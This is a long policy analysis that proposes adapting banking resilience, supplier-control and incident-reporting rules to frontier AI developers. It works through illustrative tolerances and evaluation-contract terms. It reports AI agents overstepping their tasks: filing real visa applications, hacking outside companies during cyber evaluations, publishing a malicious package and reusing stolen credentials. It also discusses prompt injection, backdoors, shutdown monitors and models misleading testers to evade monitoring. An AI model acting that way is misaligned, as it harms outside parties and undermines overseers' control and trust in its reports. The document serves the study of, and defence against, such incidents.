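# Operational resilience, outsourcing and incident-reporting rules for frontier AI developers

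## Operational-risk rules and why they are proposed for frontier AI

Operational risk is the risk of loss or harm from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples include a crashed payment system, a clerk's typing error, a ransomware attack and a flooded data centre. Bank supervisors formally defined the term. The Basel Framework, the capital rulebook published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), limits operational risk to loss. It includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk, so losses from a bad business plan do not count.

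Operational resilience is the ability to keep critical operations within set limits during a disruption and to recover afterwards. A critical operation is an activity whose failure would cause intolerable harm, such as processing payments at a bank. The Basel Committee, through which central banks and supervisors agree common standards, describes resilience in its guidance *Operational resilience* (2026) as an outcome of managing operational risk well. A bank does this by identifying what could go wrong, putting controls in place, checking that they work, and preparing for the failures they don't prevent.

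Officials and researchers now propose applying these rules to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One reason is that other firms now depend on those models. The other is the conduct of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Its testers had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. Within days of the disclosure, a White House task force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately, and NIST, NSA and CISA, the agencies responsible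 for technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cyber defence, published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

### Starting from the assumption of failure

The British rules are the clearest example of how resilience regulation works. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, assumes that disruptions will from time to time leave firms unable to provide their services. Each firm draws up a short list of its important business services, the UK counterpart of critical operations. These are services the firm provides to identifiable users outside it. Payroll does not qualify by itself because it serves the firm's own staff. But if a trade cannot go through without clearance from the risk department, the firm must protect the clearance process as part of the service.

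For each service, the firm then sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it may allow. The tolerance always includes a length of time and may include other measures, such as the number of payments interrupted. A firm can start by supposing that the service is down for a day and considering whether this would endanger the firm itself or, for larger firms, the country's financial stability. If not, it considers longer outages until it finds the length at which the danger begins. The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of the disruption when setting the tolerance.

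That last instruction makes the method attractive for frontier AI, where good probability estimates are hard to get. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field without stable scientific consensus, whose risk standards mostly predate general-purpose models. A developer that cannot estimate how often an agent will leave its test environment can still decide how much damage would be too much. But the uncertainty returns when firms must show that they can stay within tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, because somebody has to judge what is plausible for a system whose next version may do things the present one cannot.

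Most rules written for AI concern the trustworthiness of a model or system. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) places the EU's AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in this group. Under them, a firm has to establish that a model or system is safe, fair, accurate and properly documented. Resilience rules concern the service that uses the model, which fails if it stops or is disrupted more than its users can bear, however good the model is. A lender could meet every fairness and documentation requirement for its credit model and still be unable to lend on the day the supplier withdraws it.

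Shelby's criticism also applies to the resilience rules, because supervisors designed them around outages. He describes a credit model whose decisions get steadily worse after a new kind of customer starts to apply. The model still answers every application on time and all its availability measures stay normal, so it never breaches a tolerance measured in hours of downtime. Shelby would therefore have firms set a limit for correctness as well as availability. He relies on stylised cases rather than measured failures. Many firms also reach frontier AI only through a supplier's interface, and the supplier may change the model without notice. Shelby concedes that his remedy is hard to apply under those conditions.

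### The three families of tools and their origin

Supplier controls require a firm to vet the companies it relies on, hold them to its own resilience standard and plan for losing them. In resilience testing, the firm rehearses severe failures, including attacks, to find out whether it can stay within its limits. Incident reporting requires the firm to notify a public authority when a qualifying event occurs. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this formal notice from information sharing, the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.

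Supplier controls are the oldest of the three strands in the Basel Committee's work. A 2005 paper covered outsourcing, in which a firm has another company perform an activity that the firm would otherwise perform itself and for which it remains responsible. That concept had become too narrow by the time of the Committee's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025), which cover a broader range of third-party arrangements and, according to a BIS summary, replace the 2005 paper for banks. For example, a bank that rents an AI model depends on the supplier even if it never considered training its own.

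Separate principles and rules on resilience came later, and the Covid-19 pandemic made them more pressing. The Basel Committee (2021) issued its principles for operational resilience in March 2021 and revised its older principles on operational risk at the same time. These are guidelines, and the Committee does not check whether countries have adopted them, although it does so for its capital standards. Britain made binding rules through the PRA's *Operational Resilience* policy, which began as a discussion paper in 2018 and became final in 2021. The rules took effect in March 2022, and by Shelby's account the transitional period ended during 2025, so firms must now be able to stay within their tolerances.

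The European Union put all three families of rules into one law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. As Shelby describes it, DORA requires financial firms to manage the risks of their information and communication technology, classify and report incidents, test their resilience and control their technology suppliers. It also creates direct oversight of suppliers critical to the sector. An AI system that supports a financial service counts as such technology, so all of these duties apply to it. They fall primarily on the bank or insurer that uses the system, and DORA treats the company that trained the model as a supplier.

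### The developer as supplier and as operator

A frontier developer has two roles, of which financial regulators know the role of supplier best. Shelby cites a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which around three quarters of UK financial firms already used AI and general-purpose models made up roughly a sixth of the uses. Both figures are old for this technology. Shelby gives the example of a firm that uses one developer's model to answer customers' questions, help staff with internal work and read documents for new accounts. No single use may be critical, but if the developer fails, they all stop together, and they may stop at many other firms in the same hour. The critical third party regimes, which allow a regulator to oversee such a supplier directly, exist to address this kind of dependence.

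The developer's other role is to operate something hazardous on its own premises, like the operator of a chemical plant, and the people it harms may not be its customers. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents in which agents acted without authority in training or tests, all disclosed by four developers between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, such as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The count depends on what the developers disclosed, and the executive, whose company sells security, puts the true number above 80. Even the disclosed incidents are enough to show that a developer can cause damage before it sells anything.

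Rules written for one role can miss problems that arise in the other. The 20 visa applications did not interrupt any bank's service or count against any firm's impact tolerance. A bank that rented Anthropic's models could have enforced every contract clause on uptime, audit and exit without learning of them. The US agencies' ten practices, by contrast, are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and they cover containing the agent, preserving evidence and telling the right people. A developer could follow all of them and still leave its business customers without a fallback when it switches a model off.

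TechRadar's author also complains that the practices do not cover outsiders whom agents have harmed. This is partly right. The document contains no guidance addressed to those outsiders, but it asks developers to open a channel for reports from affected third parties. According to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyer's summary in National Law Review, the practices also include notifying everyone whose systems an agent has compromised.

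### Control incidents, near misses and cybersecurity incidents

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator used to define the task or keep humans in charge. (Their full term is "SI control incident"; SI stands for super intelligence, the present US administration's term for the most advanced AI.) Such an incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if nobody outside the company notices. A near miss is an occurrence that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The PRA (2021), a financial supervisor, already expects a resilient firm to learn from near misses as well as from incidents.

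The US statute that the agencies quote defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or a security policy. The agencies distinguish this from a control incident by noting that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident.

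Suppose a developer tests an agent on ordering spare parts for an imaginary warehouse. The mock shop fails to load, so the agent finds the login for a real purchasing account in a forgotten settings file and orders 300 pumps. This is a control incident because nobody told the agent to do this and it went outside the task its operator set. The agencies include unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. If the agent also breaks into the pump-maker's server to push the order through, it causes a cybersecurity incident at the pump-maker. If a monitor ends the run after the agent finds the login but before it buys anything, this is probably a near miss. If a thief copies the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model), that is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the agent has done nothing.

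The older definition fits the first of these cases badly. Anthropic and Microsoft both argued in filings to NIST, summarised by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), that existing federal incident definitions do not suit an authorised agent that causes harm. The difficulty is the phrase "without lawful authority", because an agent often works with credentials that its operator gave it on purpose. The second part of the statute, on broken policies, would cover some control incidents, but it gave little help to a developer deciding whether a bought pump is a security matter. The new definition may also miss an agent that respects every limit but does damage because the limits were badly drawn, since such an agent has arguably compromised nothing.

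In a variant of the example, the agent reads a product page on which a swindler has hidden an instruction to buy 300 pumps, and it obeys. This is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI system will read. The agencies define "uninstructed" to mean that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. Because the swindler directed this purchase, they class it as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a deliberately installed backdoor the same way. Hoefer defends the distinction by arguing that an attack and an unprompted purchase differ in kind, even where the headlines look alike, because somebody is trying to make the system misbehave only in the attack. The developer therefore needs better defences against the swindler, but after an unprompted purchase it has to find out why its agent exceeded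 the task.

However, the same pumps arrive with the same bill whether or not planted text caused the order. TechRadar's author calls the exclusion of planted-text cases a blind spot, and a company whose agents read untrusted email all day has reason to agree. In the first hours after an event, the developer may also not know whether planted text played any part, and so whether the definition covers the event. Other US work has a broader scope. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The White House task force, according to Hoefer, is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Rule-writers who adopt the narrow definition will need a second category for injected actions, or they will not hear about them.

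### Keeping running and stopping

The hardest problem in applying these tools from finance to frontier AI is deciding what a firm should do when something goes wrong. A bank's main duty is to keep running. The Basel Committee defines resilience as the ability to deliver critical operations "through disruption", and a British impact tolerance always includes a time limit on the disruption. A frontier developer may instead have a duty to stop during a control incident. Under the US practices, it should automatically shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. According to the National Law Review's summary of the recovery stage, the developer should not restart until it has confirmed that its monitors, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and its leadership should be satisfied with the risk. A deadline for restoring service would push the developer to restart when it may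 need to stay shut down.

The PRA accepts, however, that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a bank cannot be sure that the underlying data are sound. It does not want a tolerance to force a firm into an inappropriate action. Such cases are exceptions for a bank but could well be the norm for the operator of a hazardous agent. For that operator, the more useful figure to set in advance might be how long an agent may act outside its limits before somebody stops it.

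The problem is worst when one model serves in both roles. If the model that misbehaves in a test is also answering a bank's customers, a prudent decision to stop it causes an outage for the bank. The developer's freedom to stop the model then depends partly on whether its customers have a fallback, meaning a staffed and tested way to carry on without it. Shelby warns that a fallback can be fictional, as when a firm names human oversight as its remedy after dismantling the manual process that the humans would need.

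## Choosing which firms and operations to cover, and how much failure to allow

Bank supervisors know which firms to supervise because banks need a licence. American and European lawmakers had no list of licensed AI developers, so most chose to identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A rule-writer who wants to extend resilience rules to frontier developers can start from the laws that use this measure, then decide which of a developer's activities the rules should protect and how badly each may fail.

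### Which developers the laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, divides developers into two tiers (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a general-purpose model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases. Only the large ones must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and send California summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

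New York and Illinois adopted the same two numbers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. It takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later.

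The European Union's threshold is ten times lower and does not depend on revenue. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the AI Act presumes a model to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can contest this presumption by showing that, given its capabilities, the model poses no such risk. The provider must notify the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. One of the criteria for designation is reach, and 10,000 registered business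 users are enough to meet it.

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it in Paris and San Francisco. It must notify the AI Office but has no duties under the three state laws. It then uses another 5 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. The state laws add later training to the original run, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the start-up a frontier developer. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns companies about this. Cooley also advises firms that modify another company's frontier model to check whether the law covers them, although the California and New York definitions refer to the computing the firm itself has used.

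The start-up would still not be a large developer, and neither would a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold little last year, even if it were training the world's most capable model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised against general tests of company size for this reason, giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small firm whose models matter a great deal. California's lawmakers reduced the problem by using revenue only to sort developers into tiers. But the penalty clause, quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), applies only to large frontier developers, as does New York's, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking that fine.

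Compute is also a poor guide to the ability of distilled models. A developer who trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one can give it much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computing. The New York State Senate's original text covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. The legislature dropped this provision in 2026, so a company that only distils can now stay outside all three state laws.

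The state laws cover the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, if the developer trains above the compute threshold. But the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers, and the people who run the model there have no duties under these laws. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto, which showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang would rather judge a system by its autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works than by training compute. Their summary of New York's law includes provisions that the legislature had already repealed when they wrote, but their criticism still applies because the amended law also depends on compute.

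Companies that evaluate models for developers usually fall outside the laws as well, because they train nothing of that size. The state laws also do not count giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as "deploying" it. This exclusion is sensible because it lets outsiders test a model early, before the developer has published a transparency report. However, many of the agent incidents of 2026 happened during tests. An evaluator may run a dangerous model on its own network, behind weaker barriers than the developer's, and these laws do not require the evaluator to control or report what the model does there.

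Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as an inexpensive first filter. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists or its effects until people use it. But compute is a weak predictor of risk, because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model and the right threshold changes as training methods become more efficient. The EU's lawmakers expected this, and Recital 111 of their AI Act provides for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with tests of capability. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature conceded in its own Act that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk too.

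The right test for resilience rules depends on which of the developer's two roles is at issue. The number of firms that depend on the developer matters most when it acts as a supplier, and a designation power like the EU's can take that number into account. If the developer is operating a hazardous system, the test should be what the system can do and what it can reach. A sensible rule would therefore keep the compute filter, add a power to designate firms, and impose a few containment duties on anyone who trains or tests a frontier agent with a possible route to the outside world, including evaluators with little or no revenue.

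### The British method, step by step

A firm covered by the rules must then identify what to protect. Britain's PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers and behave in markets, published matching rules for this in 2021.

The firm first identifies its important business services. The PRA is concerned with the effect of disruption on the firm itself and the financial system, and the FCA also considers harm to customers and markets. The harm must be intolerable, which for the FCA means that customers could not easily recover from it, not just that they were inconvenienced. A bank would list payments from current accounts, for example, but probably not the monthly spending charts in its app.

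It then maps each service by writing down the people, processes, technology, premises and information that the service needs, including those that belong to suppliers. The map exposes weak points. For example, it might show that every payment passes through a fraud check run by one outside company, and that only two employees know how to switch to the older check.

A bank that answers to both regulators must then consider both sets of harm when it sets its impact tolerance, and it may arrive at two figures for the same service. For example, customers might face serious hardship after one day without payments, while the bank's survival might not be in doubt until the fourth day.

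Finally, the firm tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, such as losing the fraud-check company in the week when most people are paid. If it could not, it must fix the weakness. The board approves the services and tolerances, and the firm reviews them at least once a year or after a major change.

### A developer's critical operations

A frontier developer would need to change the first step before using it. The British test covers only services to outside users, so it would exclude most of a developer's dangerous activities along with payroll. Customers don't buy the safekeeping of model weights, for example. A better test for a developer is whether failure could do intolerable harm to anyone, customer or not.

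Five activities would pass this test at nearly every frontier developer. The state laws already touch on several of them by requiring large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, manage the risks of internal use and respond to incidents. But a developer can describe its approach without committing to a number. The table below sets a measurable limit for each activity. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any law, regulator or company.

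| Critical operation | What counts as failure | Illustrative tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of model weights | Weights move to a place the developer has not approved | Less than 1% of any weight file, added up over all transfers |
| Containment of agents in training and evaluation | Agents act on outside systems without permission | 500 external actions per event, and none that spends money, files an official document or changes another party's data |
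| Misuse safeguards | Filters against requests for help with weapons or hacking stop working | 5 minutes of service without a working filter |
| Public model service | Customers cannot use the model | 8 hours of complete outage |
| Ability to stop a system | Agents keep running after a stop command | 5 seconds from the command until the last agent halts |

The tolerance for stolen weights is set as an amount of data because a thief can finish quickly. At one gigabyte a second, copying one per cent of a one-terabyte file, or ten gigabytes, would take ten seconds. A patient thief would take small pieces over several weeks, so the developer has to keep a running total across those weeks rather than restart the count each day.

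Containment has two limits because some actions matter far more than others. The Anthropic model that filed 20 visa applications on a live government website would have stayed far below the 500-action limit, but its first application would have breached the second limit, which is zero. A zero limit means the developer has to stop the agent the first time and cannot treat the event as minor, though it doesn't guarantee that such an event will never happen.

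Mapping these operations would also close part of the gap in coverage. To map containment, a developer has to list the engineers on call, the barriers around the test network, the password store, the monitors, the shutdown mechanism and the cloud company whose infrastructure these systems run on. If an outside evaluator runs some of the tests, the developer has to include the evaluator's network too. The evaluator might have no obligations to the state, but the developer would have to know whether the evaluator could stop an agent within five seconds.

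The eight-hour limit for the public service is the developer's own. A hospital or bank that relies on the model may need a much shorter one, which it has to set for itself.

### A limit in hours and a limit in seconds

If a faulty update takes down the public service of a developer with the tolerances in the table, its staff have eight hours to find the fault, discuss it, return to the previous version and check that it works, which is enough time for people to make every decision.

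On the same day the developer is testing 1,000 agents on a separate task. A mistake in the network settings gives them a route to the internet, and each starts to take two external actions a minute. The time left before they use up the tolerance is the tolerance divided by the number of agents and by the rate at which each one acts:

500 ÷ (1,000 × 2) = 0.25 minutes, or 15 seconds.

If an engineer needs five minutes to read an alert, understand it and approve a shutdown, the agents would take 10,000 actions in that time, twenty times the limit. They would reach the limit in 15 seconds, and few people can even open and understand an alert that quickly. Having staff approve each action beforehand would require 1,000 reviewers, one for each agent, if each approval took 30 seconds and a reviewer could therefore handle only two a minute.

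An automatic stop could meet the tolerance. If a monitor detects the first forbidden action within five seconds and the system halts every agent within another five, the agents take about 333 actions, which leaves 167 to spare if the alarm is slow. The developer could also run a smaller test. With 50 agents, each acting at the same rate as before, 500 actions take five minutes, which is just enough time for the engineer to stop them. The tolerance therefore limits how many agents the developer may run if only a human can stop them.

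The two limits can conflict. If the test agents and the public service share the same machines, an automatic stop that halts the agents may also halt the service, and the eight hours allowed for an outage would begin. A good map would show this in advance, and the developer could then separate the two so that stopping a test doesn't cut off its customers. Where it can't separate them, or where the fault lies in the model itself, the containment limit has to come first. If the developer still doesn't know after eight hours why the agents broke out, it should accept the breach of its outage tolerance and explain it to the supervisor.

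### Whether a catastrophe can have a tolerance

Many people will object that some harms have no tolerable amount. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. No developer could decently publish a tolerance of 50 deaths. A tolerance of zero is right but doesn't help engineers, who would learn of a breach only after someone had died. The British method also assumes that people can recover from the disruption. A bank that exceeds its tolerance can apologise and pay compensation, but those remedies would do little after a pandemic.

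The reply is to set tolerances on precursors, the smaller, measurable events that come before the harm, as regulators do in other fields. Bommasani and colleagues mention the American limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million in any part a child can touch. The limit gives manufacturers something to measure before a product leaves the factory, without implying that some number of poisoned children is acceptable. The table's tolerances for weights, containment and stopping work the same way, because each is meant to trigger a response while the damage is still small.

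This reply is convincing where the harm takes several steps and each leaves a trace. An agent that attacks a power grid must first get out of its test environment, and a thief must move the weights before he can run the model. The reply is weaker where one step may be enough, such as a single conversation that gives someone expert help with a biological weapon. The developer can set a tolerance for how long its filter is out of order, but a working filter that lets that conversation through does not breach it.

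A count of forbidden actions is also only as reliable as the records behind it. Under the state laws, it is a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise the problem. If they are right, an agent's own log is poor evidence that it took no forbidden actions. The developer would do better to count from network traffic records kept on equipment the agent cannot reach.

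A developer may also treat a tolerance of 500 actions as permission for 499. British firms set their own tolerances, which supervisors can challenge. This is reasonable for outages, because a bank that fails its customers may lose them. But an escaped agent often harms people who aren't the developer's customers and can't take their business elsewhere, so the developer has less reason to choose a strict figure. A public authority should therefore set, or at least approve, the limits for containment and custody of weights, while developers and their customers can settle most questions of uptime between themselves.

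Even strict limits on precursors would not settle whether a developer should train or release a given model. Under New York's original law, a large developer could not release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed that ban in 2026, as Cooley notes, and California's law has no equivalent.

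## Controlling the developer's own contractors and suppliers

A developer that maps its critical operations will find that some rely on systems other companies own, such as an evaluator's test network or a cloud provider's machines. Bank supervisors have long held that a firm remains responsible for work it delegates. Under Article 28 of DORA, a bank that buys technology services remains fully responsible for its legal duties. The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators took the same position in their 2023 joint guidance on third-party relationships, under which a bank must meet every requirement as if it did the work itself. If a contractor loses customers' records, the bank may sue the contractor but must still answer to its supervisor for the loss.

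This is because the firm chooses the supplier, agrees the price and deadline, and can refuse to sign. The people who would suffer from a mistake can do none of this and have often never heard of the supplier. Neither DORA nor the US guidance obliges a frontier developer to manage its suppliers this way. But in 2026 models from four developers broke into other companies' systems during tests run by the same contractor, and the banks' procedure covers most of what went wrong.

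### The procedure, from classification to exit

Suppose a developer wants to hire an outside company to test whether its new model can carry out cyberattacks. It first classifies the contract by how much harm a failure would do. DORA applies its strictest rules to contracts that support a "critical or important function". The developer should treat the testing contract as critical even if it costs far less than the developer's cloud bill, because the evaluator will be running a model trained to find weaknesses in computers, probably with its usual safeguards switched off.

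The next step is to check the supplier before signing. The US guidance advises banks to look at a supplier's finances, experience, security, insurance and use of subcontractors. Article 28 of DORA adds conflicts of interest, and Article 29 requires the bank to consider whether it could replace the supplier and how much it already depends on that supplier. A developer should also ask the evaluator to demonstrate its containment, because a certificate for good office security is little evidence of how well a network built for hacking is contained.

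Article 30 requires every technology contract to be in writing and to cover, among other things, where the supplier works and keeps data, the quality of service, help during an incident, and termination. A contract for a critical function must also include measurable performance targets, duties to report problems, tested contingency plans, rights of access and audit, and a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the bank moves elsewhere.

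The bank enters each contract in a register, marks those that support critical functions and gives the register to its supervisor on request. A developer's register would be most useful when a supplier reports a breach, if it showed which models that supplier could access, on which dates and through which accounts.

The bank keeps monitoring the supplier after signing, because the supplier's staff, software or finances may change. It also has to look at the supplier's suppliers, which the Basel Committee's 2025 principles on third-party risk cover as "nth parties". For an evaluator, these might include the company that rents it machines and the freelancers who write its test scenarios. The contract should state which work the evaluator may subcontract and hold the subcontractor to the same terms.

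Finally, the bank plans its exit while relations with the supplier are still good. For critical functions, Article 28 requires an exit strategy that lets the bank leave the supplier without disrupting its own business. A developer leaving an evaluator has to cut off the evaluator's access to the model and recover its own data. It should also make sure the evaluator keeps the test records, since the developer may need them if somebody discovers a defect later.

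### What each supplier can see, change or lose

A single questionnaire for all suppliers would miss most of what matters, because a developer's suppliers can hurt it in very different ways.

| Supplier | Can see | Can change | Can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud or data-centre operator | Traffic and usage, and possibly model weights if its administrators can reach the machines | Network settings, hardware and access permissions | The weights, or the service itself |
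| Evaluation company | How an unreleased model behaves, and the transcripts of its tests | The test network, the targets and the monitoring | Control of a running agent, or its login to the model |
| Data-labelling firm | Training examples and instructions that reveal the developer's plans | The examples from which the model learns | Confidential project files and its workers' personal data |
| Software package | Anything that the program using it can read, including passwords | What that program does | The developer's passwords, to an attacker who takes over the package |
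| Analytics vendor | Who uses the developer's products, and how | Code on the developer's web pages, if its tracking script runs there | Customers' names, email addresses and habits |

The banks' procedure works least well for software packages. Volunteers write many of them and give them away, so there may be no contract and nobody to audit. The developer has to rely on technical measures instead. It can specify the exact version it uses, wait some days before installing a new one, and run the package where it can't reach any secrets.

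A supplier that could not cause an outage can still expose customer data, so a developer that classifies suppliers only by the outage they could cause will underrate some of them. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a company it used to measure traffic on the website for its API customers. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, which could help someone write those customers a convincing fraudulent email. OpenAI said that no chats, passwords or payment details were taken. By OpenAI's account, Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and handed over the affected data on 25 November, so OpenAI learned exactly whom to warn only 16 days after the intrusion was noticed. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel and widened its security reviews of other vendors. It could leave at once because its products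 did not depend on the service, whereas no developer could drop its main cloud provider that quickly.

### The tests at Irregular

Irregular is a security company that tests unreleased models for frontier developers. In the tests at issue, it built simulated company networks, and each model had to break in and retrieve hidden information. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to anyone, but they missed a little-known real domain when naming one of the companies. The test network also had a working connection to the internet.

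Irregular's customers believed their models had no internet access during the evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's prompt told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and reports that neither company knew the connection was open. Irregular calls the access unintentional. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that Willison quotes in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). All three companies describe the open connection as a mistake, but their accounts don't establish who opened it or what each side had written down about it beforehand.

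The result for Anthropic was three incidents across six test runs, the earliest in April. In four of the runs, a model attacked the real company with the same name as the fictional one, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, Python's public package registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from it to get further into the company's network. In the remaining run, a model broke into an internet-facing application at a third company.

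The three incidents went unnoticed for months. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* distinguishes the causes of the two cases. OpenAI's agents escaped from its internal test environment through an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's incidents involved the open connection at Irregular. Anthropic started its search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found the three incidents on Friday 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

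So the customer discovered the breach and told the contractor. Irregular then checked its work for other customers. It told the relevant developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had hacked another company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the model also changed the company's internal systems. OpenAI reported a break-in through the same test environment.

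Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The model guessed a password at one company and found the other two companies' credentials in public online repositories. Google had known since the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It told the three companies and notified authorities, but saw no need for a public announcement. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's reason was that its safety checks had worked as intended because the model stopped each time before doing further damage. This is a weak argument, because the model stopped only after it had got in, and the barrier that should have kept it out did not exist.

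### Whose failure it was

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that these events came from one badly configured test environment and so show a problem with managing a supplier. In Constantin's view, the public misread them as four developers losing control of four models, which would have been evidence of what models can do. Constantin is mostly right, since models from four developers did much the same thing once they had the same open connection.

 

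Anthropic was also at fault. It lists precautions that both sides missed: testing every route to the internet before the start, watching the tests as they ran, and reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. It decided to fix the problems "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is the same principle that applies to banks. Irregular says it usually delivers such evaluations in 48 to 72 hours. A customer that accepts such a short turnaround should expect less checking unless it does some itself.

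The two companies' accounts also conflict on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the whole issue to a single scenario and regards the disclosures as "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents arose in a different scenario. If several scenarios shared the open connection, every customer has to search its past tests, not just those that used the one Irregular identified. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that a shared cause does not make several break-ins one incident. He also points out that Irregular's account has no dates and names nobody responsible for the fixes, so outsiders can't check it.

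Reading transcripts would have been an inefficient way to find the problem. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If a reviewer had read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%.

The reviewer would have needed to read about 15,400 to have an even chance. Software can read faster, but Irregular explains that ordinary security monitors raise alarms throughout such a test, because the model is supposed to be hacking something. An engineer would have found the open connection in a minute, before any model started work, by trying to open an outside website from the test machine.

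### Terms for an evaluation contract

The table below drafts the main terms that a developer and an evaluator could agree. The time limits are illustrative.

| Term | Draft wording | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | The evaluator blocks every outside connection except those to the addresses listed in the schedule. Instructions to the model do not count as a barrier. | The parties had different ideas about internet access |
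| Verification by both parties | Before each set of tests, each party separately tries to get past the boundary and checks that no fictional name belongs to a real organisation. Testing starts when both have signed the results. | Nobody found the open connection or the real domain |
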